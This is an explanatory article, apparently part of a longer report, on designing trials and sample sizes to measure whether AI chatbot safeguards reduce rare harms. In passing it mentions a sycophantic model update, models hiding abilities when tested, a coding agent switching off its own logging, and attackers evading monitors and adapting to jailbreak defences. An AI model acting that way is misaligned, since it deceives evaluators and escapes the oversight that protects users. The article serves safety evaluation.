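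Combinations can also perform worse than their parts. OpenAI tested the components of the GPT-4o update separately and each looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. According to the guidelines, detecting such interactions takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect of one component.

### A protocol for a safeguard that responds to distress

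Suppose a chatbot already shows a hotline number when a classifier detects signs of suicidal thinking. The developer could run a randomised trial to test whether adding a second step reduces self-harm. In this step, the chatbot asks whether the user will call, responds to whatever is holding them back, and offers to help them write to someone they trust.

1. Eligibility: The trial is open to adults who agreed in advance, at a time when they were not in crisis, to take part and to let researchers check their hospital and death records. A user enters with the first message that scores above a fixed cut-off on the classifier, which stays the same throughout. Anyone in immediate danger gets the full emergency response and does not enter the trial.
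2. Assignment: The system records that the user is eligible, and only then does chance decide the group. The user stays in that group for six months, in every conversation and on every device.
3. Arms: The comparison group gets the hotline number and the chatbot's usual replies. The other group gets the same, plus the second step. Both groups use the same model and receive any urgent fix on the same day.
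4. Primary outcome: The researchers count the users who die by suicide or receive hospital treatment for self-harm within six months. The people who classify the records don't know the groups.
5. Secondary outcomes: These are contact with a crisis service within a week, distress after a month, and the quality of a random sample of replies, as judged by clinicians who don't know the groups.
6. Harms of over-intervention: In both groups, the researchers record how many users abandon the conversation, stop using the chatbot, receive an unwanted visit from the emergency services, or say that they felt dismissed or will avoid mentioning suicide again.
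7. Analysis: The researchers compare all users as assigned, and they register the analysis before the first user enters. They will claim a benefit only if p < 0.005. They also state in advance that a reduction in self-harm of less than 10% would be too small to justify the second step.
8. Stopping rule: An independent board compares the groups after a third and after two-thirds of the expected cases of self-harm. It pauses the trial if the group with the second step has more self-harm and p < 0.05, and stops early for benefit only if p < 0.001. It also pauses the trial at once if the hotline number fails to appear in either group.

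Contact with a crisis service would be an easier primary outcome, because it is more common and happens sooner. But it is only a surrogate endpoint for self-harm, and the trial of online skills training shows that offering help can increase self-harm. Self-harm is rare, so using it as the primary outcome would require a much larger trial.

The protocol includes the harms of over-intervention because many of the people the safeguard reaches will not need help. On Koko, 18% of flagged users said they were not in crisis, and another 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Some of these denials were probably untrue, since about four in ten of those who denied being in crisis and answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. But a novelist or a worried parent who keeps getting questions about calling a hotline may give up on the chatbot, or learn to hide what the conversation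 is about. Hiding the topic would also make the safeguard look better in the developer's logs, which is another reason to use hospital records.

Under the stopping rule, the board should pause the trial on moderate evidence of harm, because a harmful second step would injure more people each week the trial continued. If the second step had no effect, chance would trigger this pause in only about 4% of trials. Stopping early for benefit requires much stronger evidence, because early results that cross a threshold tend to exaggerate the effect.

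### What each result would justify

The possible results, with invented figures, fall into four kinds.

| Result | Risk of self-harm relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.91) |
| Null and precise | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Null and imprecise | 0.97 (0.72 to 1.31) |
| Negative | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.37) |

The positive result would let the developer claim that, among consenting adults whom the classifier flagged, adding the second step to the hotline number reduced serious self-harm by about 20% over six months. The guidelines recommend stating the population, comparison and period in this way. The developer would need more evidence to extend the claim to teenagers, people whose distress the classifier misses or a very different model. The result also would not show which part of the second step helped. If many more users given the second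 step felt dismissed or stopped using the chatbot, the developer would have to weigh this against the reduction in self-harm.

A precise null result would justify dropping the second step, or at least no longer claiming that it prevents self-harm, because the interval excludes the 10% reduction that the protocol set as the minimum. It would not show that the hotline number is useless, since both groups saw it. If the null result were imprecise, the second step could be preventing more than a quarter of self-harm or increasing it by almost a third. The company could conclude only that the trial was too small, and it would mislead its users if it reported "no evidence of harm".

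After a negative result, the developer should remove the second step, even though p is about 0.007, which does not meet the threshold for claiming a benefit. Developers of other chatbots with similar features would have reason to test them, though a different way of talking to suicidal users might still help. If the clinicians had rated the replies with the second step as better, the trial would also have shown that their idea of a good reply can favour a safeguard that increases self-harm, which every developer who relies on similar grades would need to know.

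## How large must a study be when the harm is rare?

Researchers learn about a harm mainly from the cases they observe, so they need more users or conversations to study a rarer harm. Some harms are so rare that a study may include no cases.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a model replies to n prompts and none of the replies is harmful. If each reply has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

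(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand named this the "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch (1995) used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to warn surgeons about keyhole operations. None of the published series he examined reported damage to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

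If a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, produces no harmful replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or one in 174. If a test of 100,000 conversations produces none, the bound is three in 100,000. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, the first result is compatible with as many as 57,000 harmful conversations a day, and the second with as many as 300.

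These bounds hold only for prompts like those in the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

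The rule also assumes that the researchers would notice any harmful reply. For about 700,000 conversations, it gives a bound of 0.4 per 100,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* registered a much higher limit of 2.9 per 100,000 for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour in a sample of that size. The paper assumed that its audit would reliably find only behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds.

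### Comparing two groups

Showing that a safeguard reduces the rate of a harm takes more data than showing that the rate is below some limit. Let p₁ be the rate without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it, and let each group have n independent conversations. When the harm is rare, the variances of the two observed rates are about p₁/n and p₂/n, so the standard error of their difference is about √((p₁ + p₂)/n).

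Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect, at the 5% significance level. The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, using the standard values that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) list in *Statistical primer*. A result is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the additional 0.84 makes that happen 80% of the time. Squaring 2.80 and rearranging gives

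n ≈ 7.85 (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Rate without safeguard | Reduction | Conversations per group | Harmful cases in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 | 50% | 471,000 | 71 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 20% | 3.5 million | 636 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 10% | 14.9 million | 2,834 |
| 1 per 10 million | 50% | 471 million | 71 |

The last column shows that the number of harmful cases needed depends on the size of the reduction, not on how rare the harm is. Detecting a 50% reduction always takes about 71 cases. GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, so a trial of a safeguard that halved this rate would need about 1.3 million replies per group.

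The formula also gives the size of the trial of a second step after the hotline number. Suppose 1% of flagged users in the comparison group would die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm within six months. At the stricter level of p < 0.005, the formula's constant rises from 7.85 to 13.3. The trial would need about 60,000 users per group to detect a 20% reduction and 253,000 to detect a 10% reduction, the protocol's minimum. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, as OpenAI estimates, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users would have 750,000 such users. The largest chatbots therefore have enough users in distress for such a trial, but getting their consent and access to their medical records would be harder.

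A study with 80% power also misses one real effect in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, because missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to a trial of whether a safeguard injures people. Detecting a change from 10 to 5 per 100,000, or from 5 to 10, takes 780,000 conversations per group at 95% power, compared with 471,000 at 80%.

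### Several conversations from one person

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same user tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ. For a rare harm, ρ is roughly the chance that another conversation with the same user is harmful, given that one is. If ρ = 0.1 and each user has 20 conversations, a user with one harmful conversation will have on average 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 more. Harmful conversations therefore cluster by user, and researchers learn little more from a cluster than from a single case.

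To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user. The design effect here is 2.9, so detecting a drop in harm from 10 to 5 per 100,000 takes about 1.4 million conversations per group, from 68,000 users.

The required sample grows further when some users have far more conversations than others. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a version of the design effect for groups of unequal size. If users still average 20 conversations but the standard deviation is 40, the design effect rises from 2.9 to 10.9.

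A ρ of 0.1 may be too pessimistic for very rare harms, because ρ tends to shrink as an outcome becomes rarer. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites community trials in which ρ for maternal deaths was at most 0.00051, which would add only 1% to the sample here, but it notes that estimates for such rare outcomes are unreliable. Deaths among mothers in the same district are also a poor guide to repeated conversations about a dangerous subject by the same chatbot user. A developer could estimate ρ from its own logs, or avoid the problem by counting users who had at least one harmful conversation. With that count, detecting a halving would take about 71 affected users.

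Benchmarks have the same weakness because they often contain many prompts written from one template. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would give about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a test with no failures would be roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

### The evidential ceiling

A clean test changes how confident anyone should be that a model is safe, and Kaur calculates by how much. Suppose a model is either unsafe, with a harm rate of p, or acceptable, with a rate of rp, where r is less than 1. The probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ if the model is unsafe and (1 − rp)ⁿ if it is acceptable. The ratio of the two is

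Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the clean test. With 520 prompts and possible rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

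When harm is fairly common, a test with no harmful replies can be stronger evidence than a test with one. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, it should give about five harmful replies to 520 prompts, so a result of only one still favours the acceptable rate. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.1%, one harmful reply favours the unsafe rate and is stronger evidence than a test with none.

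To find how rare a harm a test can address, let τ be the largest value of Λ that would count as useful evidence, and N the largest number of prompts anyone could afford. Setting Λ equal to τ and solving for the rate gives

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

If useful evidence must at least halve the odds (τ = 0.5), the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one (r = 0.5), and N is 100,000, then p_min is about 1.4 per 100,000. Below that rate, even a clean test is not useful evidence. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget.

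The right value of τ depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ should be 0.01. A test with no failures then needs 915 prompts to meet this standard for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and clustering raises the boundary. It also assumes a budget of 100,000. With the 700,000 conversations that OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, the boundary would drop to 0.2 per 100,000. Kaur therefore proves that every budget has a limit, and that the limit moves only in proportion to the budget.

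A more skilful test can move it much further. Suppose a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, runs a campaign of attacks and fails. How reassuring that is depends on how often the team would have succeeded against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. The table uses invented rates, the first three of which are Kaur's.

| Red team | Succeeds against unsafe models | Succeeds against acceptable models | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds that the model is unsafe |
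|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | Divides them by 9 |
| B | 90% | 85% | Divides them by 1.5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | None |
| D | 50% | 1% | Divides them by 2 |

Teams A, B and C have the same success rate against unsafe models, but only A's failure is strong evidence of safety. Team D succeeds less often than B, but its failure is more informative because it almost never breaks an acceptable model. If the unsafe rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate half that, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign by team A.

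A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each attack builds on the last. To learn the rates in the table, a developer has to run the same campaign against one model known to be dangerous and another known to be acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build dangerous models for this purpose but almost never report how often their tests catch them. These comparisons still overstate the evidence if the model under test hides its abilities when it recognises a test.

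### Grading only the likely cases

Graders can save most of their effort by focusing on conversations where harm is likely. Suppose a screen flags 1% of conversations, and these contain 90% of the harm. If the overall rate is 10 per 100,000, the rate among flagged conversations is 0.9%, and a safeguard that halves harm lowers it to 0.45%. The formula gives about 5,200 flagged conversations per group.

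Collecting those 5,200 still takes about 520,000 conversations, slightly more than the original 471,000, because the screen misses a tenth of the harm. Screening therefore cuts the amount of grading by a factor of about 90 but does not reduce the traffic a trial needs. That traffic requirement hardly matters to a large company if the safeguard acts on each conversation separately and the outcome is the quality of the reply, but it matters a great deal if researchers have to follow people for six months.

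The screen must use only information from before the safeguard acted. A screen that reads the model's replies breaks this rule if the safeguard changes those replies, for example by halving both the number that look dangerous and the number that are.

| Per million conversations | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful among those flagged | 90 | 45 |
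| Harmful share of flagged | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Anyone comparing the two shares would conclude that the safeguard does nothing, although it has halved the harm. A screen that reads only the user's first message would flag the same kinds of conversation in both groups.

### Weighted sampling

Grading only the conversations that a screen flags does not show what the safeguard does in the rest. Researchers could also grade one in 100 of the unflagged conversations and count each harmful one they find as 100. In the trial above, each group without the safeguard would have about 47 harmful conversations among those flagged and five among the rest. The graders would probably find none of the five, but if they found one, it would count as 100 and triple the estimated total. Weighting removes the bias on average, but the more harmful conversations the screen misses, the less stable the estimate is.

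Weighting works better when researchers can generate as many replies as they like. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then collected replies from that version. They gave each reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000. In 500 replies from the unsafe version there will be about 50 harmful ones, each with a typical weight of 0.001, and

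50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to prompts, concentrating on those where a model tends to fail. For failure rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, it reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate.

Angell and colleagues also show why testing only one reply per prompt can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. Users can also make repeated attempts by pressing "retry".

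These methods could compare a model with and without a safeguard using far fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the unsafe version has to produce every kind of harm the original does, or the estimate will miss some of them. The weights also depend on probabilities, which a computer can calculate for a model's replies but nobody can calculate for a particular person attempting suicide. A trial of self-harm can therefore recruit people at high risk, but it cannot use these weights to adjust its results for everyone else.

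### Milder events and shared data

Another approach is to reach a severe event through a series of milder ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Their method finds the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, say, searches near those prompts for still longer replies, and repeats. If each step keeps one reply in ten, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million:

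P(severe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … = 0.1⁶.

This takes hundreds or thousands of replies instead of millions. But it works only for harms that vary by degree, such as the length of a reply, so it can't be used for a leaked password. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts artificially, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

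Researchers could run a smaller trial by counting a milder, more common event instead of the severe one. Suppose a coding agent tries to switch off its own logging in 10 of every 100,000 tasks, and one in 1,000 of those attempts leads to a disaster. Disasters then occur once in 10 million tasks. A trial would need 471,000 tasks per group to test whether a safeguard halves the attempts, and 471 million per group to test whether it halves the disasters.

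The smaller trial, which counts attempts, can show how much the safeguard reduces disasters only if the share of attempts that end in disaster stays at one in 1,000. If half of all attempts are clumsy and harmless, and the safeguard stops only those, attempts fall by half but disasters do not fall at all. Attempts are a surrogate endpoint for disasters, and validating that surrogate would require data on disasters themselves.

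Companies could also pool their data, as Hickey and colleagues suggest for hospitals that cannot recruit enough patients. Five companies with 200,000 conversations each could together detect a halving of the harm rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000, if the conversations were independent. Each company should randomise its own users, so that differences between products affect both groups equally, and all five need the same definition of harm. The average result could still hide a safeguard that works in four products but increases harm in the fifth. Pooling also makes the sample only five times as large, while studying a harm that occurs once per 10 million conversations instead of 10 times per 100,000 takes a thousand times as much data.

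### What trials can and cannot reach

Vaccine researchers have faced a similar problem. Doctors in the United States began using RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in 1998. Within a year, it was clear that the vaccine sometimes caused a dangerous blockage of the bowel. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the rate at roughly one in 4,670 to one in 9,474 infants. The trials before approval had found signs of this harm but were too small to confirm it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

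The trials of the next two vaccines enrolled more than 60,000 infants each, enough to reveal a risk of that size, and found none (recounted in *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*). Later studies in several countries found a smaller risk of about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants (listed in *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*). That is fewer than two extra cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants, so only monitoring after approval could detect it.

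Large AI companies can run trials much bigger than these. They can measure a safeguard's effect on faults in a model's replies that occur in a few of every 100,000 conversations, and on rarer faults if the effect is large. They can also study serious self-harm among users whom a classifier has flagged, if they have consent and access to medical records. But detecting a 10% reduction in a harm that affects one in 100,000 ordinary users would take about 149 million users per group.

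In principle, a chatbot that handles billions of messages a day could supply the 942 million conversations needed to study a harm that occurs once in 10 million. Finding the 71 harmful ones is harder. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 94,000 false alarms. If researchers counted every alarm as a case, the false alarms would obscure the difference between the groups, and the trial would need about 630 billion conversations per group. People would therefore have to check the alarms, and the grader would have to miss very few real cases.

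Monitoring after release can catch some harms that trials miss, if someone also measures use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-harm incidents linked to chatbots have increased, but that chatbot use has grown much faster, and that the risk per use has therefore fallen. A change in who uses chatbots could also produce such a fall.

No trial can measure a safeguard's effect on a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Such events are rare, and if one user without the safeguard started a pandemic, people in both groups would die, so comparing the groups would not show the safeguard's effect. Waiting does not help much either, because by the rule of three, 30 years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to about 10% a year.

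When a test finds no failures, conclusions depend heavily on prior beliefs. Two standard starting assumptions, both meant to be neutral, give expected failure rates of 0.10% and 0.19% after a test of 520 prompts with no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, therefore recommend using all relevant knowledge available and stating it openly, instead of relying on a supposedly cautious upper bound.

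Evidence about catastrophes has to come from the steps that lead to them. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps people with parts of a dangerous task. Red teams that can tell unsafe models from acceptable ones can test whether a safeguard holds. Developers can also plant harmless imitations of an attack in real traffic and count how many their monitors catch. If the monitors catch all 300 planted attacks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the miss rate for attacks of that kind.

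Multiplying such figures together can understate the risk, because the attackers who get past a monitor are probably more skilled than average. Suppose 1% of attackers get past the monitor and 5% of people with the model's help can complete the task. Multiplying gives a one in 2,000 chance of success. But if half of the attackers who get past the monitor could complete the task, the chance would be one in 200, ten times as high. Neither the planted attacks nor a trial with novices would have revealed the difference.

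## Would an effect found in a trial survive full rollout?

Even a large, properly randomised trial can mislead about how well a safeguard will work after general release. The trial measures its effect for a few weeks or months, while only some people have it. After release, everyone has it, people have time to adjust to it, and the underlying model keeps changing.

### Blocked users who go elsewhere

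A simple comparison of two groups assumes no interference, meaning that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the safeguard. Misusers can easily break this assumption by opening another account when the safeguard blocks them.

Suppose 2,000 people use a chatbot to write scam messages, and each carries out one scam a month with its help. The developer tests a safeguard on a random half of accounts, and it blocks 80% of the scammers in that half. Of the 800 people it blocks, 400 succeed from a second account in the control group, 300 switch to another company's chatbot and 100 give up. After full release, the safeguard blocks 1,600 people. Every account now has the safeguard, so 1,400 of them switch to another company's chatbot and 200 give up.

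| Scams per month | Before the trial | During the trial | After full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accounts with the safeguard | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| From accounts without it | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Moved to another company's chatbot | 0 | 300 | 1,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,800 |

The trial compares 200 scams with 1,400, a reduction of 86%. After release, scams using this company's chatbot fall by 80%, but the total number of scams falls by only 10%.

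To write this down, let Y(z, s) be the number of scams from a group's accounts for each scammer assigned to that group. Here z is 1 for the group with the safeguard and 0 for the group without it, and s is the share of all accounts that have it. The trial estimates

Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2,

whereas the effect of full release on the company's own product is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

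Including the scams that moved to the other company leaves an effect of −0.1.

A company responsible only for its own product may care most about the −0.8, but the public should care about the −0.1. A law requiring every company to adopt the safeguard could still achieve more than the 10%, because scammers would have fewer other products to switch to.

Interference can also hide a benefit. When Facebook deleted a comment in a short thread, other people in the thread broke fewer rules. A trial that randomised users would have spread that benefit across both groups, so the difference between them would not have included it.

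### What larger and longer trials cost

A developer can measure interference by varying the share of accounts that have the safeguard. In the scam example, the safeguard could cover no accounts in some regions, half in others and all in the rest. Unprotected accounts would produce 1.4 scams per scammer in the half-covered regions and 1.0 in the uncovered ones. The extra 0.4 would be scams that had moved from protected accounts. Comparing fully covered regions with uncovered ones would give the correct effect of −0.8, if scammers did not disguise their location.

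Regional trials can also measure harm that moves to another company's product, if the harm happens where the user lives. Hospital records of self-harm would include people who had switched chatbots. Police records of scams would be less useful, because the victims may live outside the region.

The main drawback of randomising whole regions is lower precision. Suppose a trial has 20 regions with 50,000 users each, and the intracluster correlation is only 0.0001. The design effect is 1 + 49,999 × 0.0001, or about 6, so the million users provide about as much information as 167,000 individually randomised users. With only ten regions in each group, one local scandal could also distort the result. For a coding agent, organisations are better units than regions because they are smaller and more numerous, though employees can still use their personal accounts.

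Long holdouts show whether a benefit lasts, but people changing accounts can distort the results more when the holdout is small. If 2% of accounts stay without the safeguard, the holdout includes 40 of the 2,000 scammers. The safeguard blocks 1,568 of the other 1,960. If just one in 20 of those blocked finds an account in the holdout, scams there rise from 40 to about 118, and the safeguard appears to prevent 93% of scams instead of 80%. The developer could reduce this error by assigning people by verified phone number instead of by account, and by leaving out accounts opened after the trial began.

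### Misusers who learn

A short trial measures a safeguard before determined misusers have adapted to it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that a combination of defences lowered the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 33% to 11%, and an adaptive attacker's success rate from 72% to 48%. The relative reduction was half as large against the adaptive attacker, although the reduction in percentage points was about the same.

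Running the trial for longer only partly shows how misusers will adapt to the safeguard. During the trial, half of all accounts lack the safeguard, so a misuser's easiest response is to switch accounts. After full release, anyone who wants to keep misusing that chatbot has to defeat the safeguard, so misusers have the strongest reason to adapt only after the trial ends. Developers can prepare by giving a red team weeks to practise against the safeguard, and can keep measuring its effect monthly after release. Both are expensive, and a red team may miss attacks that thousands of misusers eventually find.

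Some safeguards have a theoretical limit on their lasting benefit. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* considers systems that decide whether to help based on information that a misuser can copy, such as a claim to be a nurse. If the system gives useful answers to honest people, it will also help misusers who imitate them, and the paper derives a minimum for how much help a misuser can get in the worst case. An early trial might find less misuse than this minimum implies, because few people have yet learned what to imitate. The paper proposes adding a credential that is hard to copy, which means giving up fully open access.

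### Ordinary users who adjust

People with no bad intentions also change their behaviour. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, found no study that evaluated a safeguard after users had a chance to adapt. It also calls young people an unusual case, because the people a safeguard is meant to protect may be the ones trying to get round it.

One kind of adjustment is habituation, in which a warning loses its effect through repetition, as Twitter's prompt did. Suppose a warning changes what 20% of people do the first time they see it, 10% the second time and 5% every time after that. In a short trial where each user sees it twice, the average is 15%. Over a year in which each user sees it 20 times, the average is 6%. A developer can estimate this decline by measuring the effect separately for the first, second and later warnings. False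 alarms may speed up the decline because, according to the review, they can lead people to stop trusting or using a safeguard.

Over-reliance can also shrink the effect. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of every 10,000 answers, and users check half of its answers with a pharmacist, who catches every mistake. Ten dangerous answers then go uncaught. The developer adds a safeguard that halves the dangerous answers to ten. If users still check half of what they read, five go uncaught. If they hear about the safeguard and check only a quarter, 7.5 go uncaught, and harm falls by 25% instead of 50%. If they stop checking, all ten go uncaught and the benefit disappears.

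Risk compensation means becoming less careful when one feels better protected. It usually offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit, but in one well-known case, better equipment led to no visible fall in accidents.

### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which keeps the car more stable, especially on wet roads. They performed very well on test tracks. An analysis of past crashes in Germany predicted that fitting them to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

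Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested the opposite prediction. The theory of risk homeostasis holds that people accept a certain level of risk. Because better brakes do not change that level, the theory predicts that drivers will use them to drive less cautiously, and accidents will not fall in the long run. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS and recorded their accidents in real traffic. The two groups had different types of crash, but their overall crash rates did not differ.

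Despite that result, the brakes may have had some benefit. By the sample-size formula for rare harms, a trial needs about 1,200 crashes across both groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction, and about 2,800 for a 10% reduction. One city's taxi drivers are unlikely to have had that many severe crashes.

Early data on ordinary American cars showed a similar pattern, however. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found that cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the agency estimated little or no net reduction in accidents so far. Drivers were not randomly assigned to cars with ABS, so this comparison could be confounded. The taxi trial did not have that problem, and it also found that taxis with and without ABS had similar numbers of crashes but of different kinds.

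Researchers disagree about the cause. Some have observed that drivers with ABS follow the car in front more closely, as risk compensation would predict. The British laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with ABS. It suggested that the design of the brakes kept many people from benefiting, even those who understood them. For instance, younger men may find it physically easier to brake as hard as the system requires. Monash University Accident Research Centre's *Evaluation of Anti-lock Braking Systems Effectiveness* called the real-world evidence "thin and equivocal" and noted that studies had rarely separated the different systems sold as ABS.

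The developer's next step depends on the cause. It could advertise a chatbot safeguard less if users relax too much because of it, but should redesign the safeguard if users do not know how to respond to it. A field trial, unlike the test track, can still measure the overall result without identifying the cause, because it counts accidents after drivers have reacted. A chatbot trial would be less informative than the taxi trial if its users did not know they had the safeguard, since they could not become less careful in response to it until the company announced it.

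### Moving models and changing users

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how much AI improves human performance. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Most of the studies did not test safeguards, but three of the problems the interviewees described would also affect a safeguard trial.

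Models can change during a study. One interviewee's team had planned a cybersecurity trial around a public model that could run code and install tools. By the time of the interview, a model with the same name refused many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If participants use different versions at the same time, the comparison between groups may be biased.

Users also change as they learn to use a model. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. This makes it hard to compare a trial with a later one, even if the participants are the same. Safety decisions often depend on how people would use a model after years of practice, and a trial of today's users may be weak evidence of that.

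People in a control group may also be able to get the intervention they are supposed to go without. Someone told to use only the internet can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas a drug trial patient on placebo usually can't obtain the drug. Safeguard trials mostly have the opposite problem, because people assigned the safeguard can use a chatbot that lacks it. If a safeguard halves the harm from one chatbot, but its users have 40% of their risky conversations on chatbots without it, the harm to those users falls by only 30%.

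The interviewees suggested several remedies. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. Researchers could lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to breaking the rules. They could also study the phased releases that companies already use for practical reasons. But tight control makes a trial less like ordinary use, while longer and more realistic trials give people more opportunity to share tips and break the rules.

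A developer testing its own safeguard can keep the model fixed more easily than these researchers could, because only one of them worked at an AI company. The developer has less control over what users learn or which other chatbots they use.

### What has to stay the same

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating one study as evidence about a specific configuration, not about AI in general. For a safeguard, these are the parts of the configuration most likely to matter:

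| What should stay similar | A change that could alter the effect | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's failures without the safeguard | The new model makes fewer mistakes, or different ones | Have the new model reply to the same conversations with and without the safeguard |
| How well the safeguard detects danger | A classifier trained on the old model's replies misses the new model's | Have people label a fresh sample of replies |
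| The interface | A crisis notice moves from the conversation to a menu | Run a short trial of the new layout |
| The users | More teenagers join, or people become more practised | Compare effects by age and experience |
| The alternatives | A rival releases a chatbot with fewer restrictions | Track harm outside the product |

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* uses the term "portability trap" for a system that works in one population or setting and fails in another. A safeguard that reduces harm among adults at work could fail in this way if a developer moved it unchanged to an app for children.

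Even if the safeguard reduces bad replies by the same percentage on a new model, it may prevent fewer of them. For example, a safeguard that halves the rate of bad replies prevents 20 per 100,000 on a model that would otherwise give 40, but only five on a better model that would otherwise give ten. The percentage reduction may also change. In the test of layered defences, it fell by half when the attacker adapted.

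Repeated trials can show how much an effect varies from one version to the next. For example, a safeguard might reduce harmful replies by 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% in large trials on four successive models. The average reduction is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 40%. But a developer about to release a fifth model needs a prediction for that model. If the effects vary randomly between versions, the 95% prediction interval runs from a 57% reduction to a 7% increase. The effect also shrank with each model, so it may well be below average in the fifth. Four trials are too few to tell whether this decline is due to chance, but the pattern is a good reason to run a fifth trial.

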